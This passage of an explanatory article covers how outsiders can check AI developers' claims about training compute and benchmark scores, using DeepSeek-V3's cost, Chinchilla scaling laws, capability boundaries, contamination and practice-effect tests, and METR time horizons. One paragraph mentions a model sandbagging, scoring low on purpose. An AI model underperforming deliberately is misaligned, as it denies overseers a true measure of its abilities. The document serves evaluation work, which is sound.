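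This check would miss false figures that were consistent with each other. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens in 5.3 million GPU-hours and then reported half of each, the calculated speed per chip would still be 343 trillion operations a second. The calculation therefore supports the view that the reported run was feasible without secret hardware, but it cannot confirm that this was the run DeepSeek carried out.

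### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3's technical report adds 119,000 GPU-hours for extending the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for post-training (the training that follows pre-training), for a total of 2,788,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the price V3 became famous for.

Many readers took this figure as the cost of creating the model. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, compares $5–6 million for V3 with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and calls V3 cost-efficient. But DeepSeek's report states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data. The figure is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, so it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips or keeping them between runs. Renting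 the same 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million.

The omitted experiments can cost more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, most of it on research and experiments rather than the final runs of released models. DeepSeek's spending may be divided differently.

Part of the saving is nevertheless real. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 12 times V3's. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so nearly all of the difference comes from V3 using far fewer parameters for each token. The comparison with GPT-4o is less certain because Epoch AI's estimate for that model ranges from 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 to 15 times V3's compute. The popular comparison of costs implies a factor of about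 18.

### Training that 6ND leaves out

If D includes only the pre-training text, the formula leaves out the compute used in later training. For V3 this hardly matters, since post-training took 0.2% of the GPU-hours. It matters more for reasoning models, which go through extensive reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) states that pre-training typically used 100 times as much compute as post-training until about September 2024. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI allows for additional training that used anywhere from 1% to 30% as much compute as the underlying model. It also cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, which is why Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much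 more than a year.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate. The model first generates attempts, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training on an attempt takes about 6 more. An outsider would need to know how many attempts the developer generated and how many it discarded. The hardware method is also less reliable here because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when a model generates text one token at a time. Assuming the usual 30% to 50% utilisation could therefore overstate the compute considerably.

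When a model is trained by distillation, meaning it learns from the outputs of a stronger model, it is unclear how much of the stronger model's compute to count. Suppose model M trains with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and part of its data is 200 billion tokens written by a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters. Generating that text takes 2 × 400 billion × 200 billion operations, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which adds about 5% to M's total. But if training the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including it makes the total nearly 18 times as large. Both totals are defensible, because M could not have learned what it did without the teacher, but the teacher may have had other uses and other students, and counting all of its training compute toward each of them would count the same compute many times. Epoch AI raises this question about synthetic data and leaves it open.

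During post-training, DeepSeek used distillation to transfer reasoning ability to V3 from one of its R1 models, and the cost table doesn't include R1's training. The 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a sound estimate of V3's own pre-training, but some of V3's performance in mathematics and programming depended on compute that this figure leaves out. An outsider who knew only the official total might therefore overestimate the efficiency of DeepSeek's methods. Developers could remove much of this doubt by stating whether training involved a larger or more expensive model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training did not.

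### Estimates for models with undisclosed inputs

Most leading developers publish neither N nor D, so outsiders have to use weaker evidence. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The table shows six of them. The range for GPT-4o comes from Epoch AI's separate analysis of OpenAI's spending.

| Model | Estimate (10²⁵ FLOP) | Range (10²⁵ FLOP) | Epoch AI's label | Main evidence |
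|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | not given | High-precision | Parameters and training tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | not given | Low-precision | Training hardware and duration |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 1 to 5 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 | 1.1 to 10 | Low-precision | Anthropic's comments on cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 5 to 20 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
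| o3 | none | 1 or more | Speculative | Likely base model and OpenAI's resources |

Even good estimates are rough. In Epoch AI's wider database, the most confident grade means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. For the other two grades, the factors are 10 and 31.

To estimate a model's training compute from benchmark scores, as it did for GPT-4o, Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that relates scores to compute among models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The model was more efficient than its peers, so someone who relied on the estimate might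 have wrongly accused DeepSeek of hiding most of its compute.

These estimates cannot be used to check a benchmark score, because calculating them requires assuming that the score is right. If contamination had raised GPT-4o's scores, it would also have raised the model's estimated compute, and the two would still agree. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of how scores relate to compute. It also does not use the method for reasoning models such as o3, whose scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering.

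Estimates of a model's training compute can differ when they are based on different kinds of evidence. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its analysis of OpenAI's spending assumes that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has about the same peak 16-bit speed as an H800, so even the smallest cluster and shortest run would give 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI considers its evidence on the cluster and duration better than its evidence on the FLOP, which suggests that the list's figure is too low.

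Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and a higher figure for GPT-4.5 would strengthen that conclusion. Every earlier GPT model had taken more than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training if that pattern had continued. At 40% utilisation, this would have occupied about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, or three quarters of the computing capacity that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

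Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. It argues that new post-training methods could match a model's overall performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, but that OpenAI had neither the time nor the data to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Including experiments, however, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. The argument is indirect because it rests on estimates of spending and on a reading of OpenAI's commercial situation.

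This account fits figures OpenAI has since published on its models' pre-training loss, which measures how well each model predicts text before post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4 on this measure and that GPT-4.5 was about level with the later GPT-5.5. One would expect this if OpenAI had put little extra compute into pre-training the early GPT-5 models. But a lower loss can also come from better data or methods, and OpenAI acknowledges that it measured the loss on a small amount of text.

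Outsiders have even less information about the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's list contains none of them, and its *Data Insights* findings from mid-September to 18 November 2026 include no training-compute estimate for any of them. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, but its list has no figure for GPT-6 Astra to check this against.

An outsider can still estimate the most compute a training run could have used from the developer's total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Using all of them for one 90-day training run at 40% of the 16-bit peak would have produced about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but only about half of OpenAI's capacity went to research and training that year. A report that OpenAI had trained a model with 10²⁹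 FLOP by the spring of 2026 would be false, because OpenAI couldn't have come close to that total even by running every chip at its full 8-bit speed for those 90 days.

Available compute could not rule out a reported run of 10²⁷ FLOP, because the whole fleet could do that much in 17 days. The ceiling is even less useful for checking smaller runs. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), a single Microsoft site could already have repeated GPT-4's training about 70 times in the 90 to 100 days that the original took.

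## Comparing a score with what scaling laws predict

An outsider who has estimated a model's training compute can ask how well models trained with that much compute usually perform. Researchers understand the relationship between compute and performance best for loss, the model's average error in predicting text. Test scores tend to rise with compute, but much less regularly than loss falls.

### Predicting the loss

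The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind. In 2022 they trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data, and used the answer to build a model called Chinchilla. Their formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers choose to fit the results:

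- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. It shrinks as N grows, at a rate set by α.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited training data, and it shrinks as D grows.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the results of 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of the runs, leaving out five outliers.

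| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best number of tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The original constants did not fit the recovered data. They also contradicted the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla, which two other methods in the original paper supported. Hoffmann and colleagues also reported an implausibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs.

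The discrepancy had two causes. The published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. Hoffmann and colleagues also averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so their fitting software stopped before it found the best constants. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this mistake.

Small changes in the constants matter because losses differ so little between models. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants predict a loss of 1.92 and the refitted ones predict 1.97. According to the refitted formula, lowering the loss from 1.97 to 1.92 would take about ten times as much compute. If the refitted constants are right, someone who used the original ones could mistake a normal loss for a sign of poor training.

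The paper's main advice, to increase parameters and training tokens at the same rate, still held. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust to various changes. However, the formula is less reliable for models much larger than those used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) reports that on one collection of runs the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. With a restricted selection of runs, the error far outside the range was another four times as large. A close fit to small models is therefore weak evidence that the formula will accurately predict the loss of a much larger one.

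Outsiders can seldom use the formula directly because most developers do not publish their losses. Published losses may be measured on different texts, and a model that predicts code well may predict novels badly. Most cross-checks therefore have to use test scores.

### Why a smooth loss can produce an erratic score

Suppose a calculation takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The model's skill at each step may improve gradually as its loss falls, but its score will stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. Researchers call such a jump emergence. Giving credit for partly correct answers removes some of these jumps but not all.

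Other irregularities are harder to explain. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores change with loss. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to predict. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss decreased, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

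Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean trend in one study but not in another that offered fewer answer choices. On CoQA, a reading test, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. These results come from two research projects that may share flaws. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could make scores more predictable, but until then they advise researchers to confirm that a scaling law holds in their own setting before relying on it.

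Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research showing that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities at the same loss, even if their sizes and architectures differ. Similarly, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that three sizes of OpenLLaMA, an open model, began to improve on each task at about the same loss. But when an outsider compares models from different companies, the training data differs.

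Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by using existing test scores in place of loss:

1. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.
2. They used principal component analysis, a method for summarising many related measurements, to reduce each model's scores to three numbers. These accounted for about 97% of the variation between models.
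3. For each new task, they used the weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating these three numbers to performance on the task.
4. They used the curve to predict how the stronger models would do.

Within a model family, the first of the three numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But some families performed much better than others with the same compute, so compute alone predicted performance across families poorly. The summary numbers predicted it much better, even on four tasks that researchers had described as emergent. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models' results, although OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published some predictions for models that did not yet exist, and these held up well on new models such as Llama 3.1 405B.

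This is good evidence that some scores are predictable, but it does not contradict the finding that most of the 46 tasks were irregular. Ruan and colleagues tested fewer tasks and used other test scores, which are closer to the skill in question than loss is.

The summary numbers are harder to interpret. Kearns (2025), in the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main one is largely a proxy for model size. In the thesis, a method that separated size from ability was better at predicting scores on tests not used to fit it. If Kearns is right, Ruan and colleagues' method can still show that a score is surprising, but its summary numbers should not be read as measurements of distinct abilities.

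### How high models with the same compute usually score

A more direct check is to compare a score with the highest plausible score for the same amount of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated a capability boundary for each of six benchmarks. Only 2% of models trained with a given amount of compute score above this boundary. They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from a public leaderboard of open models, and tested another 2,400 models themselves by the same procedure. All the models had been post-trained, but the compute figure covers only the pre-training of their base models.

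The formula for the boundary is

y = y₀ + Lσ(a + βz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here y is the score and z is log₁₀ of the compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a z of 24. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, so the score starts at a floor of y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. The parameters a and β set where the rise happens and how steep it is. L and β mean different things here than in the loss formula.

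Suppose the floor is 25%, the ceiling is 60%, a is −47 and β is 2. The boundary is then 34% at 10²³ FLOP, 51% at 10²⁴ and 58% at 10²⁵. The first tenfold increase in compute adds about 16 points, and the next adds about 8.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the 98th percentile of the scores, rather than through the middle as an ordinary fit would. They used a penalty of 0.98 for each point a model scores above the curve and 0.02 for each point it scores below. Raising the curve reduces the penalty for the models above it and increases the penalty for those below. The two effects balance when 2% of the models are above the curve.

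Taking the highest score at each level of compute would give too much weight to outliers. One small model, Benchmaxx, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, while the next-best model built on the same base model scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but the model's name suggests that someone had tuned it for benchmarks.

The table gives the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP. To test whether the boundary was stable, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and counted how many models from the next period scored above that curve.

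| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP (%) | Stable from one period to the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8 | Less so |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 53.9 | No |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5 | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | Yes |

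On the four stable benchmarks, between 0% and 4% of later models scored above the curve; the target was 2%. Accounting for compute improved the predictions only moderately. Across all six benchmarks, the share of models above the curve in the following period differed from the target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Many of the models are variants of the same few base models, so the data cover far fewer levels of compute than there are models.

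The mathematics boundary rose so much that 54% is a poor guide to recent models. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of their study period. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A small model released in 2026 could therefore score far above 54% in mathematics without the score being suspicious.

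To check a new mathematics score, an outsider needs a boundary fitted to recent models. Zhang and colleagues tested only the most informative models and recovered nearly the same boundaries as they would have by testing them all, using about 20% of the resources, or about 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

The method is less useful for the leading companies' closed models. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose with compute among frontier models with known compute. But Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, so compute can't be used to judge those scores.

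### Judging a score far above the boundary

Suppose M has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. This is slightly less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the curve never falls as compute rises, so M's boundaries are no higher than those in the table. The developer reports 61% on GPQA and 53% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro score is plausible, but the GPQA score is at least 18 points above its boundary.

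Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since a score of 61% has a standard error of about 3.5 points even on a test with only 198 questions. A modest error in the compute estimate would not explain it either, since the boundary is only 42.4% even at 10²⁴ FLOP. That leaves five main explanations, any of which may account for part of the gap. In the table below, M's peers are other models trained with similar compute.

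| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different test conditions | Run M through the leaderboard's procedure | M's score falls towards the boundary |
| Contamination | Give M and its peers new questions of the same kind | M's score falls much more than its peers' |
| Training on the type of task | Fine-tune M and its peers on the same practice questions | The peers catch up |
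| Distillation | Train a similar model on text from the same stronger model | The similar model also improves greatly |
| Better training methods | Use the developer's method to train another model | The other model also exceeds the boundary |

The tester should first check the test conditions, because the boundary applies only to scores obtained by the procedure used to fit it. For example, a score on GPQA Diamond should not be compared with the curve for the leaderboard's version of GPQA, and neither should a score from a run in which M had several attempts or a web browser.

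Suppose the developer had used majority voting, and M scores 54% under the leaderboard's procedure. The difference in procedure then explains 7 points of the excess. On new questions M scores 43%, a drop of 11 points, while its peers' scores drop by 1 point on average, so about 10 points of M's score probably came from questions it had memorised. Its score of 43% on the new questions is close to the boundary and needs no special explanation.

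Distillation, better methods and practice on the type of task would all still be possible explanations if M had also scored 54% on the new questions. Other developers often reproduce a training method even though it is expensive. Zhang and colleagues observe that useful improvements usually spread to several models, whereas a high score from only one model may come from leaked questions or tuning for one benchmark.

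A score above the boundary is not in itself evidence of cheating. The boundary is set so that about 2% of models exceed it even if every developer is honest. Checking all six benchmarks raises the chance that a model exceeds at least one boundary. That chance would be 11% if the model's six results were independent. Results on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure is probably lower, but still above 2%. The best developers will also exceed the boundary more often than average, and their scores are the ones outsiders are most likely to check.

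The boundary is less helpful for finding scores that are too low, because 98% of models are expected to fall below it. If M scored only 25% on GPQA, which is what random guessing would give, the boundary would show that other models had done much better with similar compute, but not whether M was badly trained, badly tested or sandbagging. Predicting M's score from its other results, as Ruan and colleagues do, is more informative because it gives an expected score for M itself. If M fell far short of its expected score on just one test, a tester would have good reason to try fine-tuning or a different scaffold on that test.

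### Looking for leaked questions in AIME 2025

Zhang and colleagues also checked a group of models for contamination. The AIME 2025 questions appeared in February 2025, so only models released afterwards could have trained on them. MATH-500, an older mathematics test, came out before any of the models in the comparison. If the newer models had memorised AIME questions, their AIME scores should be higher than their MATH-500 scores would predict.

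To test this, they fitted the equation

logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if the model came out after AIME 2025, otherwise 0)

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If AIME and MATH-500 scores both follow S-shaped curves as compute increases, plotting the logit of one against the logit of the other should give roughly a straight line. γ measures how far the newer models lie above that line. If γ were 0.4, for example, a newer model would score 60% on AIME where an older model with the same MATH-500 score would score 50%.

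Zhang and colleagues compared 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores. Their estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They found no clear sign of inflated scores but did not rule out modest contamination.

This result does not rule out contamination in any particular model, because a few contaminated models would hardly change the group's average. A significant shift would not have proved contamination either. If developers had started training more on competition mathematics in early 2025, AIME scores could have risen faster than MATH-500 scores without any leaked questions.

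### Giving every model the same practice

A model can also gain an advantage on a test by training on the same type of task, without seeing any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not regard this as misconduct. They argue that it is hard to detect and probably impossible to prevent, so a fair comparison should give every model the same training on that type of task before the test.

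They compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. For each benchmark they fitted

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × (1 if the model is newer, otherwise 0)

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is the training compute, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. The number θ is the average advantage of models trained after November 2023 over older models with the same compute. Reports on models from about that time began to describe practices such as adding questions and answers to the pre-training data.

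The newer models had a clear advantage at first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this fine-tuning, the advantage almost disappeared.

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage before practice (points) | After practice (points) |
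|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |

The extensive fine-tuning removed the newer models' advantage but did not hide real differences between models. Those with more compute still scored higher afterwards, and the fitted formula explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K.

To test their explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned older models on the practice material and compared them with the same models before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions had an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to that of the newer models. After both versions received the same further practice, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

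They also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the tester gives the model only the question and checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. The newer models had almost no advantage in this format. When the tester listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, their advantage rose to 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, removing the list of options cut their advantage to 0.8 points. Most of the newer models' lead therefore seems to have come from skill at answering multiple-choice questions, not from greater knowledge or memorised answers.

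Practice also made scores easier to predict from compute. Without practice, the older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until their training compute reached about 10²² FLOP. After 64,000 practice questions, their scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63% before practice. Some of the apparent unpredictability of test scores may therefore come from differences in how familiar models are with the task.

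The tester would fine-tune M and several peers on the same science questions, none of them from GPQA, then retest them all. If M's lead disappeared, its GPQA score would be poor evidence of an unusually efficient training method. The score could still be accurate for the model as released, and anyone who wanted a model to answer such questions without further training would have good reason to choose M.

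The method requires access to each model's weights or to a service for fine-tuning it. It also requires a large supply of suitable practice material, which for many tasks is expensive or does not exist. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that if a developer has trained on private data for a task, an outsider may have no comparable data for training the other models.

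## Comparing a result with other tests and with the trend over time

An outsider who doesn't know a model's training compute can still check whether one of its scores fits the others. This works because a model that does well on several hard mathematics tests will usually do well on another. The tester predicts the doubtful score from the model's other scores, which can be done with the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), then examines the difference between the predicted and reported scores.

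### Predicting one score from the others

The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's ability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals D should score 50%.
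- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes D.

Epoch AI estimates all these values together from a table of scores and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the table covers 59 benchmarks and yields an ECI for 264 models.

A model's predicted score depends on the benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. On a steep benchmark, a small error in estimating a model's ability therefore produces a large error in its predicted score.

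To check model M's 62% on benchmark B, with invented values, a tester would:

1. estimate M's ability from its other scores, which give an ECI of 140. The score on B has to stay out of this estimate, because an inflated score would raise M's apparent ability and make itself look more plausible.
2. look up B's difficulty (145) and slope (0.08).
3. calculate 0.08 × (140 − 145) = −0.4, which gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or 40%.
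4. subtract this from the reported score, leaving 22 points to explain.

Honest scores also vary around their predicted values. Epoch AI estimates the typical scatter as 2s√(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected score and s measures how noisy the benchmark is. If s is 0.10 for B, the scatter is about 10 points. M's ability is also uncertain. If its 90% interval runs from 137 to 143, the expected score could be anywhere from 35% to 46%. Allowing for both sources of uncertainty, M's score is about 2.1 standard deviations above the prediction. Roughly 2% of honest scores would be that far above, so the gap is a good reason to read M's logs but not enough to justify an accusation.

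Before applying the formula, the tester has to rescale the scores. Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as zero, so a prediction of 40% on a test with four options per question corresponds to a raw score of 55%. It similarly adjusts the top of the scale for benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions.

The check can fail if the other scores are unreliable. Some of the scores in the index come from developers, and when a model has several results on one benchmark, Epoch AI uses the highest. If a developer inflated every score by a similar amount, the model's estimated ability would also rise, and no single result would stand out. METR's time horizons are also among the 59 inputs, so a published ECI may already be partly based on the time horizon that someone uses it to predict.

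### What a single number leaves out

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an earlier version of the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. This slightly overstates how well the formula predicts scores, because the same scores were also used to estimate the models' abilities.

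Some of the prediction errors seemed to depend on the developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above its prediction on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below its own. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. It is therefore not unusual for a Claude model to beat its predicted coding score, but it would be more suspicious if the model beat the prediction by far more than earlier Claude models had.

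It is also unclear what C measures. In psychology, a test's construct validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. Two mathematics tests should agree with each other, and more closely than either agrees with a history test. If they don't, there is little reason to think they measure mathematical ability in particular.

Kearns looked for distinct abilities in the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. A standard factor analysis, which searches for hidden abilities that make scores rise and fall together, found one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, the abilities affect scores through an S-shaped curve, and each group of tasks has its own error term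 for quirks such as awkward wording. In this model, three factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. But a version that used the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced almost the same three factors, so most of the change seems to have come from the curve. Size also explains only part of why models that do well on one kind of task do well on others. After Kearns allowed for size, the average correlation between groups of tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

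As a further test, Kearns withheld one group of tasks at a time and used the weaker models' results to predict those of the strongest fifth. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method of summarising existing scores. That improvement is not statistically significant, and one group of tasks accounts for about 70% of it. For someone checking a score, the more useful finding is that a model's other scores are a much better guide than its size, whatever those scores measure. Predictions from size alone had an average error of 3.56 and were worse than both other methods on all 19 groups.

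### Forecasting two time horizons

The index can also predict results on a different scale. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation, while GPQA Diamond alone explained 75% and the median benchmark 62%. But the line is so steep that a difference of 0.2 units on the study's ability scale doubles the predicted time horizon, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other.

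In February 2026 a forecaster used this approach to estimate the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR published them. The forecaster refitted the index to ten benchmarks of hard reasoning or agentic work (tasks a model carries out in many steps with tools), then related ability to time horizon across eight models that METR had already measured. Only four benchmark scores were available for Opus and three for Codex, and the two models had just one benchmark in common.

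The calculation put Opus far ahead, largely because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published their most favourable results, and settled, partly by personal judgement, on about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including an exceptional one on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster added the model to the fit, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-bench Pro rose. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had a new result. When only a few models have taken a benchmark, adding one more can change the benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the estimated ability of every model scored on it.

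The table compares the forecast with METR's estimates. The Opus figure comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The Codex figure comes from Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex hits 6.5-hour task success horizon per METR analysis*, a report on a little-known website. The last column gives only a rough range, based on METR's statement that the choice of tasks often makes estimates uncertain by a factor of two in both directions.

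| Model | Forecast (hours) | METR's estimate (hours) | Half to double METR's estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 6 to 24 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.25 | about 6.5 | 3.3 to 13 |

The Codex figure predates a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, so the corrected value could be as low as 5.2 hours, which is still within a factor of two of the forecast. But this was an easy test to pass, because guessing the same number for both models, anywhere between 6 and 13 hours, would also have landed inside both ranges in the table. The forecast put Opus ahead of Codex, as METR's estimates do, but only by 5%, while METR's estimate for Opus is almost twice its estimate for Codex. The refit with Gemini reversed the order and made the forecast worse.

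The mismatch could come from an error in METR's measurement as easily as from one in the forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a skilled human eight hours or more. Only five of the 31 have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. METR calculates that correcting for errors in task length might lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%.

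The curve that METR fits to the results can also lower a model's estimated time horizon when the model does better on short tasks. When METR counted Opus's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The change made the curve steeper, so it dropped to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

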